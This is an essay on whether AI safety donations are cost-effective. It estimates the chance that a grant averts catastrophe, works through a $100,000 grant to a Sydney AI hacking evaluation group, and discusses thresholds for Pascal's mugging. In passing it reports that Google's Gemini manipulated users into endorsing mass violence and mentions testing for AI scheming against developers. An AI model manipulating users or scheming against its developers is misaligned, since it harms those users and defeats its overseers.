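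In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among other funds, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund, which pays for AI safety work. The model scores each fund under eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to a heavy extra weight on avoiding harm. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* adds a discount for cluelessness, the possibility that our best guess about whether a fund's effects are good or bad is arbitrary. Users can set this discount separately for six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years ahead, and can leave out any period.

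Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges that the newer model does not distinguish between a fund whose grants become less likely to succeed as it grows and one whose grants become more likely to backfire. Suppose that, as two funds grow, the expected reduction in risk from a typical grant falls from three in a million to one in a million. In the first fund, the chance of success has fallen from three in a million to one in a million. In the second, the chance of success is still three in a million, but the chance of causing a catastrophe has risen from zero to two in a million. Donors who are averse to harm would want to leave the second fund, but the model uses the same diminishing-returns curve for both.

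### How safety funding could do harm

The most concrete criticism of AI safety is that people who worried about AI helped create the companies that are building it. Sempere points out that the rationality community, a movement with close ties to AI safety, was involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies' success has attracted less scrupulous imitators. Warnings that AI may be powerful enough to end the world also give ambitious people a reason to want to own it.

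Sempere notes that donors can't solve this problem by funding only work that seems safe in itself, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI systems, because even harmless research can draw attention to how powerful AI may become. Donors can instead accept some chance of harm and subtract it from the expected benefit. Sempere also suggests that it may be too late for further attention to matter. This is the most convincing reply today, because few investors are still unaware of AI.

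But the reply applies only to future grants, not to estimates that divide up what the field has achieved so far. If the field's part in founding these companies raised existential risk by two percentage points, that would cancel Sempere's highest estimate of its benefits.

Critics also name routes to harm that remain open however famous AI becomes:

- Visible safety work may persuade governments and executives that a problem is under control when it isn't. Researchers have reasons to encourage that belief, since they depend on the field's reputation and may want jobs at the companies.
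- Researchers may publish a finding that makes AI more capable or more dangerous, because a paper helps their careers.
- A company with a respected safety team may find it easier to recruit engineers, who then speed up its other work.
- Rules may slow down careful countries or companies more than careless ones, and leave the careless ones in the lead.
- Fixing small failures may prevent the minor disasters that would have frightened people into preparing for a major one. This could also work the other way, if a minor disaster left society weaker.

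When a grant could backfire, its value depends on whether it is more likely to avert a catastrophe or to cause one, because raising the risk of extinction by one in a million is as bad as lowering it by one in a million is good. A common reply is that a harm would have to be enormous to outweigh even a small chance of preventing extinction. That is a good answer to complaints about wasted salaries, but a backfire could be that enormous. It is better to consider the particular grant. For example, a donor worried about dangerous publications can fund researchers who are willing to keep some results private, though this makes it harder for others to check and build on those results.

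Clatterbuck ranks kinds of work by how well they suit a donor who is averse to harm and uncertainty, though she warns that the ranking is speculative. In biosecurity, she puts protective equipment and air filters at the safe end, because they seem unlikely to raise the chance of a deadly pandemic and are useful even if one never comes. She puts hunting for dangerous viruses, or engineering them for study, at the other end because malicious people could get hold of the findings. For AI, she considers governance and the testing of models fairly safe. A pause in development is riskier, since malicious developers could use it to get ahead. Designing AI systems that can act more independently looks worst.

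Governance is an odd choice for the safe end. Clatterbuck herself argues that effects are hardest to predict when people react to one another, giving the example of a measure against nuclear war that makes war more likely. Rethink Priorities singles out AI policy as an area where one bad action could damage related projects, because many groups are trying to influence the same governments. Suppose a donor makes ten policy grants, each with an independent 10% chance of backfiring. If the damage stays with the grant that caused it, the donor would lose one grant on average. If one backfire discredits all the others, there is a 65% chance of losing all ten.

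## The probability that a single grant makes the difference

A price per basis point converts directly into the chance that a particular sum of money averts a catastrophe:

chance of averting a catastrophe = (size of grant / cost per basis point) × 1/10,000

At $100 million per basis point, a $100,000 grant reduces existential risk by a thousandth of a basis point, which gives it a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. The table applies the formula to the main prices from earlier sections.

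| Cost per basis point | $100 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $100 million | $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $27 million (Sempere's median) | 1 in 2.7 billion | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 27 |
| $100 million (Zhang) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion (Habryka) | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
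| $10 billion (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| $20 billion (Open Philanthropy) | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| $870 billion (Jones's baseline) | 1 in 87 trillion | 1 in 870 billion | 1 in 87 billion | 1 in 8.7 billion | 1 in 87 million | 1 in 870,000 |

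The rows measure different things. Sempere estimated what technical research has cost on average, while Zhang and Habryka gave the prices they would be willing to pay. Greaves and MacAskill meant $10 billion as an upper limit, and Open Philanthropy's figure is for a pandemic program. For Jones, the table uses the cost of the first basis point instead of his $1.2 trillion average, because even $10 billion is a tiny part of a year's GDP. None of the figures account for the possibility that a grant does harm.

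A donor who can't decide between the rows should average the probabilities rather than the prices. With equal weight on all six, a $100,000 grant has about a one-in-12-million chance of averting a catastrophe, and 98% of that comes from the first two rows. Adding more pessimistic rows would therefore lower the average only by taking weight away from the optimistic ones. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* instead takes the median of the minimum cost-effectiveness that various people would accept for work on existential risk, which is 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar. That is about $460 million per basis point, or one chance in 46 million for $100,000.

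### Effects that come in lumps

The formula assumes that a grant twice as large is twice as likely to avert a catastrophe. But a lot of what donors pay for either happens or doesn't. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions, including the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models before release. The grant matters only if the decision about the institute's future is close, because the institute will survive without the campaign if it has enough political support, and the campaign can't save it if it has too little.

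Proportional scaling can still be right in such cases, as long as nobody knows where the tipping point is. Suppose $100 of campaigning wins one vote, and the result without the donor's money could be anything from a 5,000-vote defeat to a 5,000-vote victory, with every margin equally likely. A $100 gift then has a 1-in-10,000 chance of changing the result, and a $100,000 gift has a 1-in-10 chance. The probability rises in proportion to the money, even though nearly every small gift achieves nothing.

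The chance of victory stops being proportional to the money spent if the donor learns more about the margin. If a perfectly reliable poll shows the candidate 3,000 votes behind, $100,000 buys only 1,000 votes, too few to win, while a little over $300,000 guarantees victory. Proportionality also ends once the money can cover the largest possible deficit, which here takes about $500,000.

*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* made this kind of calculation for a real candidate in October 2025. Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI safety bill, was running for Congress. According to a reader's summary, the post estimated that each $85,000 to $105,000 donated would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point, and that his election would lower existential risk by 2 basis points, which works out to between $4 million and $5 million per basis point. On these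 estimates, $100,000 in donations would have about a 1% chance of changing the result and a one-in-500,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

*Epistemic Spot Check*, a review of the model, explains that the model counts donations only if they change who wins, and that extra spending has a proportional effect if the race is close. It mainly criticizes the model for using single numbers for uncertain inputs, such as the cost of a vote and the likely margin of victory.

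*Update on the Alex Bores campaign* soon lowered the estimate, putting the effect of a $3,500 donation on his chance of winning at a little over 0.01 percentage points. A reader pointed out that the October figure had implied a little over 0.04 points, even though the race had continued to look close. If the benefit of electing Bores is still 2 basis points, the new figure raises the cost to about $17 million per basis point. The estimated chance that a donation tips an election can change fourfold within a campaign, even when the estimated benefit of electing the candidate stays the same.

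### Very large and very small sums

Proportional scaling is least reliable at the two ends of the table. For large sums, the problem is diminishing returns. Suppose the field has spent $3 billion, which is plausible given that its main funders gave or planned to give about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026. Suppose also that each doubling of that total removes the same amount of risk, and that the next basis point costs about $100 million. Another $100 million then averts 0.98 basis points, which is close to the table's figure of 1. Another $10 billion averts only 44 basis points instead of the table's 100, so the chance of averting a catastrophe is about 1 in 230 rather than 1 in 100.

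In the top row, correcting for diminishing returns lowers the chance for a $100,000 grant from one in 2.7 million to one in 20 million. This is the same correction that raised Sempere's price to about $200 million per basis point. Without it, $10 billion would avert 370 basis points, nearly twice the most that Sempere thinks the whole field has achieved.

MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers, says Coefficient Giving granted more than $150 million for technical safety in 2025. At that rate, $100 million would last about eight months and $10 billion more than 60 years. The foundation now gives much faster, but spending $10 billion would still mean funding many projects and organizations that don't exist yet.

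Returns can also diminish within a single fund. Sempere considered using the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark for other grants but decided against it, partly because its returns diminish fairly steeply. The fund was more optimistic when it published a fictionalized list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, telling donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

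As Zhang warned, the cost of choosing a grant matters more when the grant is small. If a grantmaker's time costs $100 an hour, two weeks of checking costs $8,000, which is 80% of a $10,000 grant, 8% of a $100,000 grant and less than 0.01% of a $100 million program.

Many real grants are smaller than $100,000. Manifund's regrantors, people who know the field and give away other donors' money, have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 each, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Two weeks of checking would cost more than half as much as the average grant. Sempere says the Long-Term Future Fund spends only about an hour on each grant, and he thinks an adviser with more time should be able to find better ones.

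An $8,000 assessment of a $100,000 grant pays for itself if it leads to a choice with at least 8% more expected effect. That seems achievable, since the assessment might reveal that a project has no qualified staff or duplicates existing work. But no assessment could distinguish a one-in-10-million chance of averting a catastrophe from a one-in-100-million chance. One commenter in the discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* pointed out that AI changes faster than global health, so estimates go out of date sooner.

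### An average grant and a chosen one

Every row of the table gives all grants of the same size the same chance of making the difference, although some grants are surely far better than others. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to measure how much better one such grant was. In August 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. It was the group's first funding. Timaeus has since merged into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At the same multiple, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the regranting program has spent in total.

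The multiple measures how much money later funders gave, not how much risk the grant averted. If it did measure risk averted, and an average $100,000 had a one-in-10-million chance of averting a catastrophe, $100,000 given to Timaeus in 2023 would have had a chance of about one in 190,000. A large later grant is some evidence that experts think the work is valuable, but Resolution still has to produce research that lowers the risk. The one-fifth share is also a guess, and Manifund chose the example in hindsight because it had turned out well. Manifund estimates a multiple of about 10 for an early grant to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers.

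A set of grants can have the same average value even if most of them achieve nothing. If one grant in 50 is worth 50 times the average, the other 49 must be worth nothing. Sempere suggests that even a whole fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, might be 100 times as valuable in one year as in another. As with researchers, a donor who can't tell the good grants from the bad can use the average.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of a few good opportunities that the professional has never heard of. This is plausible for the first few grants, but the advantage should shrink as these donors run out of people they know.

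### A $100,000 grant to test AI hacking

In April 2026, an AI safety group called Lyptus Research had run out of money. It had used $73,000 from two earlier grants, and some of its founder's savings, to start its research and publish a study of how well AI models can hack. Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* (2026) asked for $100,000 to keep a team of three together for two months while the group registered as a charity and planned larger projects. Half of the money was for staff, $20,000 was back pay for the founder, Sean Peters, and the rest was for computing, travel, fees and a reserve.

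Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor who works at the AI testing organization METR, recommended the full amount and soon added another $50,000. He explained why he trusted the group but gave no estimate of the risk its work would avert. We can make a rough estimate by listing the steps between the grant and an averted catastrophe and guessing the chance that each one succeeds if the earlier ones have.

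A reasonable guess is that the group has a 1 in 2 chance of producing useful work. Becker considered its study competent and said it compared favorably with similar work by the UK's AI Security Institute. But the group had shelved the other half of the project, on how AI models choose what to attack, and had not decided what to do next.

**A company or government uses it.** Founders Pledge reports that Google built its own tests for manipulation after the research group FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini model would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. The American government's AI testing center has also adopted a data standard from the EvalEval Coalition, to which Founders Pledge later gave $63,000. But these are successes that a funder chose to publicize. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, which assesses possible grants to the Foresight Institute's AI research hubs,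 predicts that strict requirements for formal adoption would exclude much of the hubs' work. This report uses a guess of 1 in 10.

**It still matters when the danger comes.** Tests of AI systems age quickly. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that two leading models could complete half of the hacking tasks that take human experts about three hours. Becker suspected that the most recent models could already complete all of the study's tasks. If so, researchers could no longer use the tests to tell which model was more dangerous. The guess is that a test has a 1 in 5 chance of still mattering when the danger comes.

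**An AI catastrophe would otherwise happen.** This is the starting risk, here 10%.

**The work prevents a catastrophe.** If testing and the decisions based on it could prevent a tenth of AI catastrophes, and 100 tests contributed equally, each test would prevent one catastrophe in 1,000.

**The work would not have happened without the grant.** Lyptus was out of money, but Peters had already shown that he would pay for research himself, and other groups do similar work. FutureSearch likewise argues that Foresight's existing researchers will produce results whether or not a particular donor gives. The guess for this probability is 1 in 5.

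| Step | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| A company or government uses it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| It still matters when the danger comes | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 |
| A catastrophe would otherwise happen | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The work prevents it | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| It would not have happened without the grant | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 million |

A one in 5 million chance for $100,000 is equivalent to $50 million per basis point, which falls between the first two rows of the main table. Changing a single step can change this result tenfold. If the chance that a company or government uses the work is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the probability falls to one in 50 million and the cost rises to $500 million per basis point. If one is certain to use it, the probability rises to one in 500,000 and the cost falls to $5 million per basis point.

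Errors in the six guesses can partly cancel. If each guess is typically wrong by a factor of three and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 15. But someone who is hopeful about the grant in general will guess too high at every step. If all six guesses are three times too high, the true chance is about one in 3.6 billion.

The estimate also includes the benefits of work that needs more money than the grant provides. Two months is enough to plan a project, but probably not to finish one. Peters later sketched a six-month budget of $300,000. If the useful work costs that much on top of the original $100,000, the cost of the whole project is $200 million per basis point.

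On the other hand, the chain includes only one way for the grant to help. Lyptus also wants to build up AI safety research in Australia, and could become a much larger organization, as Timaeus did. If the grant has a 1-in-50 chance of leading to 100 further projects, each as likely to avert a catastrophe as this one, the total chance triples to one in 1.7 million, although the donors who pay for those later projects could claim some of the credit. The chain also leaves out the harm the grant could do. One of the group's ideas was to collect records of how human experts carry out attacks and share them with other safety researchers. If those records leaked, they could help someone train a better hacking system.

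A larger grant to the same group might do disproportionately more good. With $300,000, Peters expected to favor cheaper studies. With $600,000, the group could hire a senior security researcher and run two or three trials comparing AI agents with professional hackers in attacks on real companies that had agreed to take part. Two such hackers cost about $30,000 a week, so a small budget rules out most of this work. Becker thought Peters kept asking for too little and suggested starting the discussion at around $500,000. He also wanted fewer funding rounds, which take up the group's time and his own.

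Most of the difference between the rows of the main table comes from the least testable step, whether work that people use prevents a catastrophe. If we keep the other five guesses, Zhang's price implies that the work would prevent one in 2,000 catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Greaves and MacAskill's price implies one in 200,000, and Jones's baseline implies one in 17 million. A funder can check whether Lyptus finishes a study and whether a company uses it, but neither result would show which of these numbers is right.

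## How small a probability counts as Pascalian

The charge of Pascal's mugging concerns the chance that a particular person or grant averts a catastrophe, which can be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely. Defenders of AI safety often answer the charge by pointing out that the risk is high, and that a 10% chance of catastrophe, for example, would not be a tiny probability. This answer doesn't address how likely any one person or grant is to avert the catastrophe.

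The two chances differ in a thought experiment where God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is a one in 10^24 chance that the stranger is telling the truth, but the stranger reminds him that the coin will decide the fate of 10^25 people. When the passer-by objects that this is a Pascal's mugging, the stranger answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%, but that is obviously no reason to hand over the wallet.

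Pointing to a high level of risk is a better answer to the Pascalian objection for governments, which could probably remove a good part of the risk if they tried. A donor with $100,000 needs a separate argument that their donation has a large enough chance of helping. One such argument is that the outcome is still open and most people are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company, so they can influence powerful people through people they know.

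That shows the chance is far higher than one in 10^24, but without a number it shows little more. A message passed along a chain of four people arrives one time in 10,000 if each person passes it on one time in ten, and one time in 100 million if each passes it on one time in 100. The leader must then act on it, and the action must avert a catastrophe. People lobbying for the opposite policy are also only four acquaintances away from the leader.

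### Cut-offs from Buffon to Monton

The simplest way to refuse a mugger is to set a discount threshold, a probability below which one treats an outcome as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities to solve the St. Petersburg paradox (Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*). In the paradox, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^*n* dollars if that takes *n* flips. Every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected winnings (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4 and so on), so the expected value is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

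In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon argued that reasonable people should treat any chance of one in 10,000 or less as zero, whether they hope for the outcome or fear it. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) translates his argument. Buffon thought that people fear death more than anything else, yet a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry that he will die in the next 24 hours. Mortality tables put the odds against it at 10,189 to one, and Buffon rounded the chance to one in 10,000.

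The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Buffon in 1762 that his principle was sound but seemed to put the threshold at one in 100,000, because people who are already ill do fear death. Buffon agreed that the mortality tables mix the sick with the healthy, but saw little need to lower the threshold that far.

The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, accepted that people ignore such risks but denied that this is reasonable: "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery with 10,000 tickets to choose someone for immediate death, and asked whether anyone with a ticket would feel perfectly easy. Buffon's argument also starts from how a man feels about the risk of his own death. It gives no reason to ignore the same chance of saving eight billion people unless the size of the stakes is irrelevant. Anyone who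 applies a threshold assumes that it is, but Buffon needed to show this.

Kosonen reports two more proposed thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the same period, chose one in 144,768. That was the difference between the chances of a 47-year-old and a 37-year-old dying within a day, which he thought would worry nobody. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

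The table applies these numbers, and a more cautious proposal by Gregory Lewis, to grants at Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point. The column headings give each grant's chance of averting a catastrophe.

| Proposal | Line | $100,000 (1 in 10 million) | $1 million (1 in 1 million) | $100 million (1 in 10,000) | Smallest grant that reaches the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore | On the line | $100 million |
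| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Count | $10 million |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Ignore | Ignore | Count | $6.9 million |
| Lewis | 1 in 1 million | Unclear | On the line | Count | $1 million |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count | Count | A twentieth of a cent |

Every grant meets Monton's threshold at every price in the previous section. Even at the $870 billion per basis point implied by Jones's baseline, a $5 gift is large enough to meet it. Tarsney makes a deliberately pessimistic assumption of a one-in-50-trillion chance for $1 million. At that rate, a $100,000 grant has a one-in-500-trillion chance, four times Monton's minimum. Buffon's threshold excludes almost every grant that AI safety donors make.

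Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, but the choice between them matters little in the St. Petersburg game. Ignoring every outcome less likely than Buffon's one in 10,000 makes the game worth about $13, while using Monton's threshold makes it worth about $50. Both are believable prices, so the paradox that inspired these thresholds gives little guidance on where to set them. For AI safety, the choice determines whether a donor may give any weight to a grant's chance of averting an existential catastrophe.

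Donors also face uncertainty about the price, and none knows it well enough to say whether a $1 million grant is above or below Lewis's one-in-a-million line. At Sempere's median price, the grant's chance of averting a catastrophe is nearly four times that threshold, and at Habryka's it is a tenth of it. Someone who gives equal weight to the six prices in the previous section's table would put the chance at about one in 1.2 million, slightly below the line.

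### Flying, voting and watching for asteroids

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis (2022) argues that people routinely prevent or insure against risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and that we consider this prudent. He therefore treats probabilities of one in a million or higher as not Pascalian. He doesn't claim that everything below that is Pascalian, though he thinks one in 10 billion reasonably might be.

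Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, which he converts to a chance of between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 on a typical flight. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Manufacturers still build planes that can land on the remaining engine, and airlines train pilots in simulators and have them plan for a failure before each takeoff. Each precaution averts only a fraction of that small risk, since a pilot who skipped this planning, for example, would probably handle a failure anyway.

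Lewis puts the chance of casting the decisive vote in an election with *n* voters at *k*/*n*, where *k* ranges from 1 in a lopsided race to 10 in a close one. If people should ignore chances below one in a million, the chance of deciding an election could not justify voting in one with more than 10 million voters, even if the race is close. At Zhang's price, a $100,000 grant has about a one-in-10-million chance of making the difference, the same as one vote among 10 million in a lopsided race or 100 million in a close one.

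His last example is asteroid defense. He puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at one in a million to one in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that someone is looking for one.

One reader objected that a small chance of *making a difference* is a more natural worry than a small chance of the disaster itself. Lewis's voting example already addresses that worry, but for his asteroid example we also need the chance that the spending prevents extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had roughly a one-in-3-billion chance of doing so. A $100,000 AI grant has about 280 times that chance at Zhang's price, and almost three times at Greaves and MacAskill's cautious price of $10 billion.

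Anyone who thinks the survey was worth the money because it could help prevent extinction therefore already accepts acting on chances far below one in a million. Others may support it because smaller asteroids can destroy a city, or because it added to knowledge of the solar system.

The everyday examples also involve much smaller sacrifices. Voting takes an hour and a preflight briefing takes minutes, so they can't show that someone should devote a career or a fortune to a one-in-a-million chance. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a related objection to comparisons with seat belts. It puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about one in 100, and suggests that people wear seat belts as a policy against that lifetime risk instead of calculating the benefit of wearing one on each trip.

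Lewis sees this problem too. He estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury, which becomes substantial over many crossings. He ends by loosening his rule to cover anything that reaches one in a million when divided up in at least one reasonable way. A cut-off doesn't determine whether a donor may add many grants together, because that depends on the choice of unit.

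### Ignoring outcomes or ignoring differences

A threshold also needs a rule for which probabilities to compare with it. Alexander Pruss's *How to discount small probabilities* (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some large number. If the top prize is $20,000, each of the 20,002 results has a chance below Buffon's one in 10,000, so someone who ignored all results that unlikely would have nothing left to evaluate. Yet the game pays about $10,000 on average and can cost at most one dollar.

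One repair is to ignore only the extremes. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call one version of this tail discounting in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that badly, or of doing at least that well, is below the threshold. Extreme outcomes count only for breaking ties. This avoids the problem with Pruss's game, because the person ignores only the very top and bottom prizes and still counts nearly all of the others.

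But tail discounting doesn't exclude AI safety grants, even with Buffon's threshold. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, catastrophe and survival are both too likely to ignore, so the improvement from a $1 million grant that lowers the risk to 9.9999% counts in full. This treats survival as a single outcome, though, and a donor who distinguishes long futures from short ones might still have to ignore the very longest.

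The same rule fails against the stranger in the alley. Heaven and hell each have a chance of about 50%, so a passer-by who uses tail discounting still counts the tiny improvement the stranger offers, multiplies it by 10^25 people and pays. To refuse, the passer-by has to ignore the possibility that both the stranger is telling the truth and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. Kosonen calls this state discounting, because it ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes.

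Under state discounting, the relevant probability is the chance of making a difference, and the table of cut-offs applies. A *Summary* of Kosonen's chapter on the far future uses the name "No Difference Argument" for the claim that our chance of affecting whether humanity goes extinct is so low that we should ignore it. Kosonen rejects this argument, partly because of what happens when everyone ignores such small chances. In her example, many defense systems could each fire at an approaching asteroid. Each has only a tiny chance of hitting it, but together they would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores that tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth.

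### How good the evidence is

Whether a probability is too small to act on may depend on its kind rather than its size. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as a lottery ticket's chance of winning, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. A person could round the second kind down to zero without rounding down the first.

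The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell made a similar proposal in a comment on Lewis's essay. He argues that as an election gets larger, the chance of casting the decisive vote falls in proportion to the growth in the number of people affected, so the case for voting stays about as strong and no particular size makes voting foolish. He would also accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction with a new asteroid-tracking program, if good statistical models supported the figure. He considers a tiny probability Pascalian when someone has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

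AI safety does much worse on this test than on Lewis's. Political scientists have records of thousands of elections, and aviation engineers can study the crashes among millions of flights a year, but AI safety researchers have no such records. Another reader of Lewis's essay imagined estimating the value of a year of safety research by multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. The product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000.

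Chappell's test doesn't rule out every AI grant, though, because he would count a probability as Pascalian only if it is both ridiculously small and badly supported. He accepts Lewis's one in a million as large enough. At Zhang's price, the chance that a $1 million grant buys is therefore also large enough, but that price is itself one of the poorly supported numbers. This makes the test less useful, because a donor has to rely on the estimate in question to judge the size of the chance.

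For badly supported numbers, Chappell points to an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that we shouldn't take explicit expected value estimates literally. As Chappell describes it, a person should combine such an estimate with what they believed beforehand, and the wilder the claim and the weaker the evidence, the more they should reduce it. A simple version uses bell curves. Suppose that before seeing an estimate, a donor expects a grant to have an effect of around zero, with a standard deviation of σ. An estimate of *X* with a standard error of *s* should then move the donor's expectation to:

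adjusted effect = *X* × σ² / (σ² + *s*²)

Let σ be 1. A claimed effect of 10 with an error of 1 then becomes 5. If the error is as large as the claim, a claimed effect of 10 becomes about 0.1, and one of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. A mugger who raises his offer without giving better evidence therefore lowers the offer's expected value. Bostrom's Pascal reacts this way until the mugger persuades him otherwise.

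This result depends on the bell curve, under which very large effects are almost impossible before any evidence is seen. The effects of grants and researchers probably vary much more widely than that. Suppose instead that a donor's uncertainty is symmetrical in orders of magnitude. Before seeing any estimate, the donor's middle guess is that $1 million has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An adviser then estimates the chance at one in a million.

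| Typical error in the adviser's estimate | Chance the donor should use |
|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Factor of 10 | 1 in 8.4 million |
| Factor of 100 | 1 in 30 million |
| No estimate at all | 1 in 70 million |

The chance in the last row is higher than one in a billion because the optimistic possibilities again account for most of the average. Even a very unreliable estimate leaves the donor with a chance well above zero. The weakness is that these results depend on the starting guess. A donor who began at one in a trillion would end up with far smaller numbers, and there is no record of past grants to show which starting guess is reasonable.

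A donor can also learn from how an estimate changes under criticism. Another comment on Lewis's essay describes a debate in which one side says a disaster is 1% likely. A minute of argument lowers that to 0.1%, and another minute to 0.01%. If the critic has five more objections of the same quality, a sensible listener would estimate where the number would end up after a longer discussion, rather than multiply 0.01% by the size of the disaster. The chain of guesses for the Lyptus Research grant gave a probability of one in 5 million, and someone who expects each further hour of scrutiny to halve it should use a lower probability now.

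### Whether the reasoning works in reverse

Another reader of Lewis's essay suggested asking whether the argument for an action supports an incompatible action equally well. Pascal has no better reason to believe that the mugger will reward him for paying than that some unseen "anti-mugger" will reward him for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel out, whatever the rewards.

Knowing that a risk is high doesn't help someone who can't tell which actions reduce it. In the most useful example, a prophet who has made 100 correct predictions warns that her country will probably explode unless every adult stamps the correct foot at the same moment, but she doesn't say which foot. Stamping the wrong one destroys the country. A campaign for the left foot is as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, even though the evidence for the danger is excellent. More research could still be worthwhile,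 such as asking the prophet which foot is correct.

The reader then applied the test to AI safety as a skeptic might have seen it in 2022, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of human-level AI in the next 200 years. The case failed because, with AI so remote, early research might just as easily speed up dangerous work or lead the field in a bad direction. Few people would now put the chance anywhere near one in a trillion. Researchers can also test their ideas on existing systems, though safety work can still backfire.

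Voting and tracking asteroids are both clearly more likely to serve their purpose than to backfire. A vote for one candidate almost never elects the other, and tracking an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit the Earth. The same can be said of an AI safety grant only if there is a specific reason to expect it to avert more catastrophes than it causes. A donor who can't tell whether a grant is more likely to avert a catastrophe or to cause one should put its expected benefit at about zero, and can decline to fund it without needing a theory of Pascal's mugging.

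In response to these tests, Lewis thinks it reasonable to cut an estimate of AI risk by several orders of magnitude if the whole subject seems outlandish, but says that we should then take the reduced estimate at face value. Suppose a donor thinks Zhang's price is too low by a factor of 100. A basis point then costs $10 billion, and a $1 million grant has a one-in-100-million chance of averting a catastrophe. If the donor's funding bar is $100 million per basis point, the grant costs 100 times too much. A donor who also rejected it as Pascalian would be counting the same doubt twice.

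This is the better way to treat a grant whose estimate has at least some basis in evidence. But it assumes that people can turn their doubts into numbers, which is hard when they can't follow the research. One commenter wrote that a layperson has to start by asking how likely the experts are to be "bullshitting them". Refusing to consider poorly supported claims at all protects such people from con artists, but it also means they sometimes ignore experts who are right.

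### What any cut-off costs

Someone may still want a fixed line, because a skilled storyteller can always defend a slightly larger number. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the problem with an example. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years with a 99.8% chance, and keeps going, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a thousandth of its value. Every exchange looks like a good one. After 50,000 of them, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a one-in-10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

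They prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is *reckless*: it recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough one.
- It is *timid*: at some point it refuses to accept a slightly lower probability in return for a larger benefit, however much larger that benefit is.
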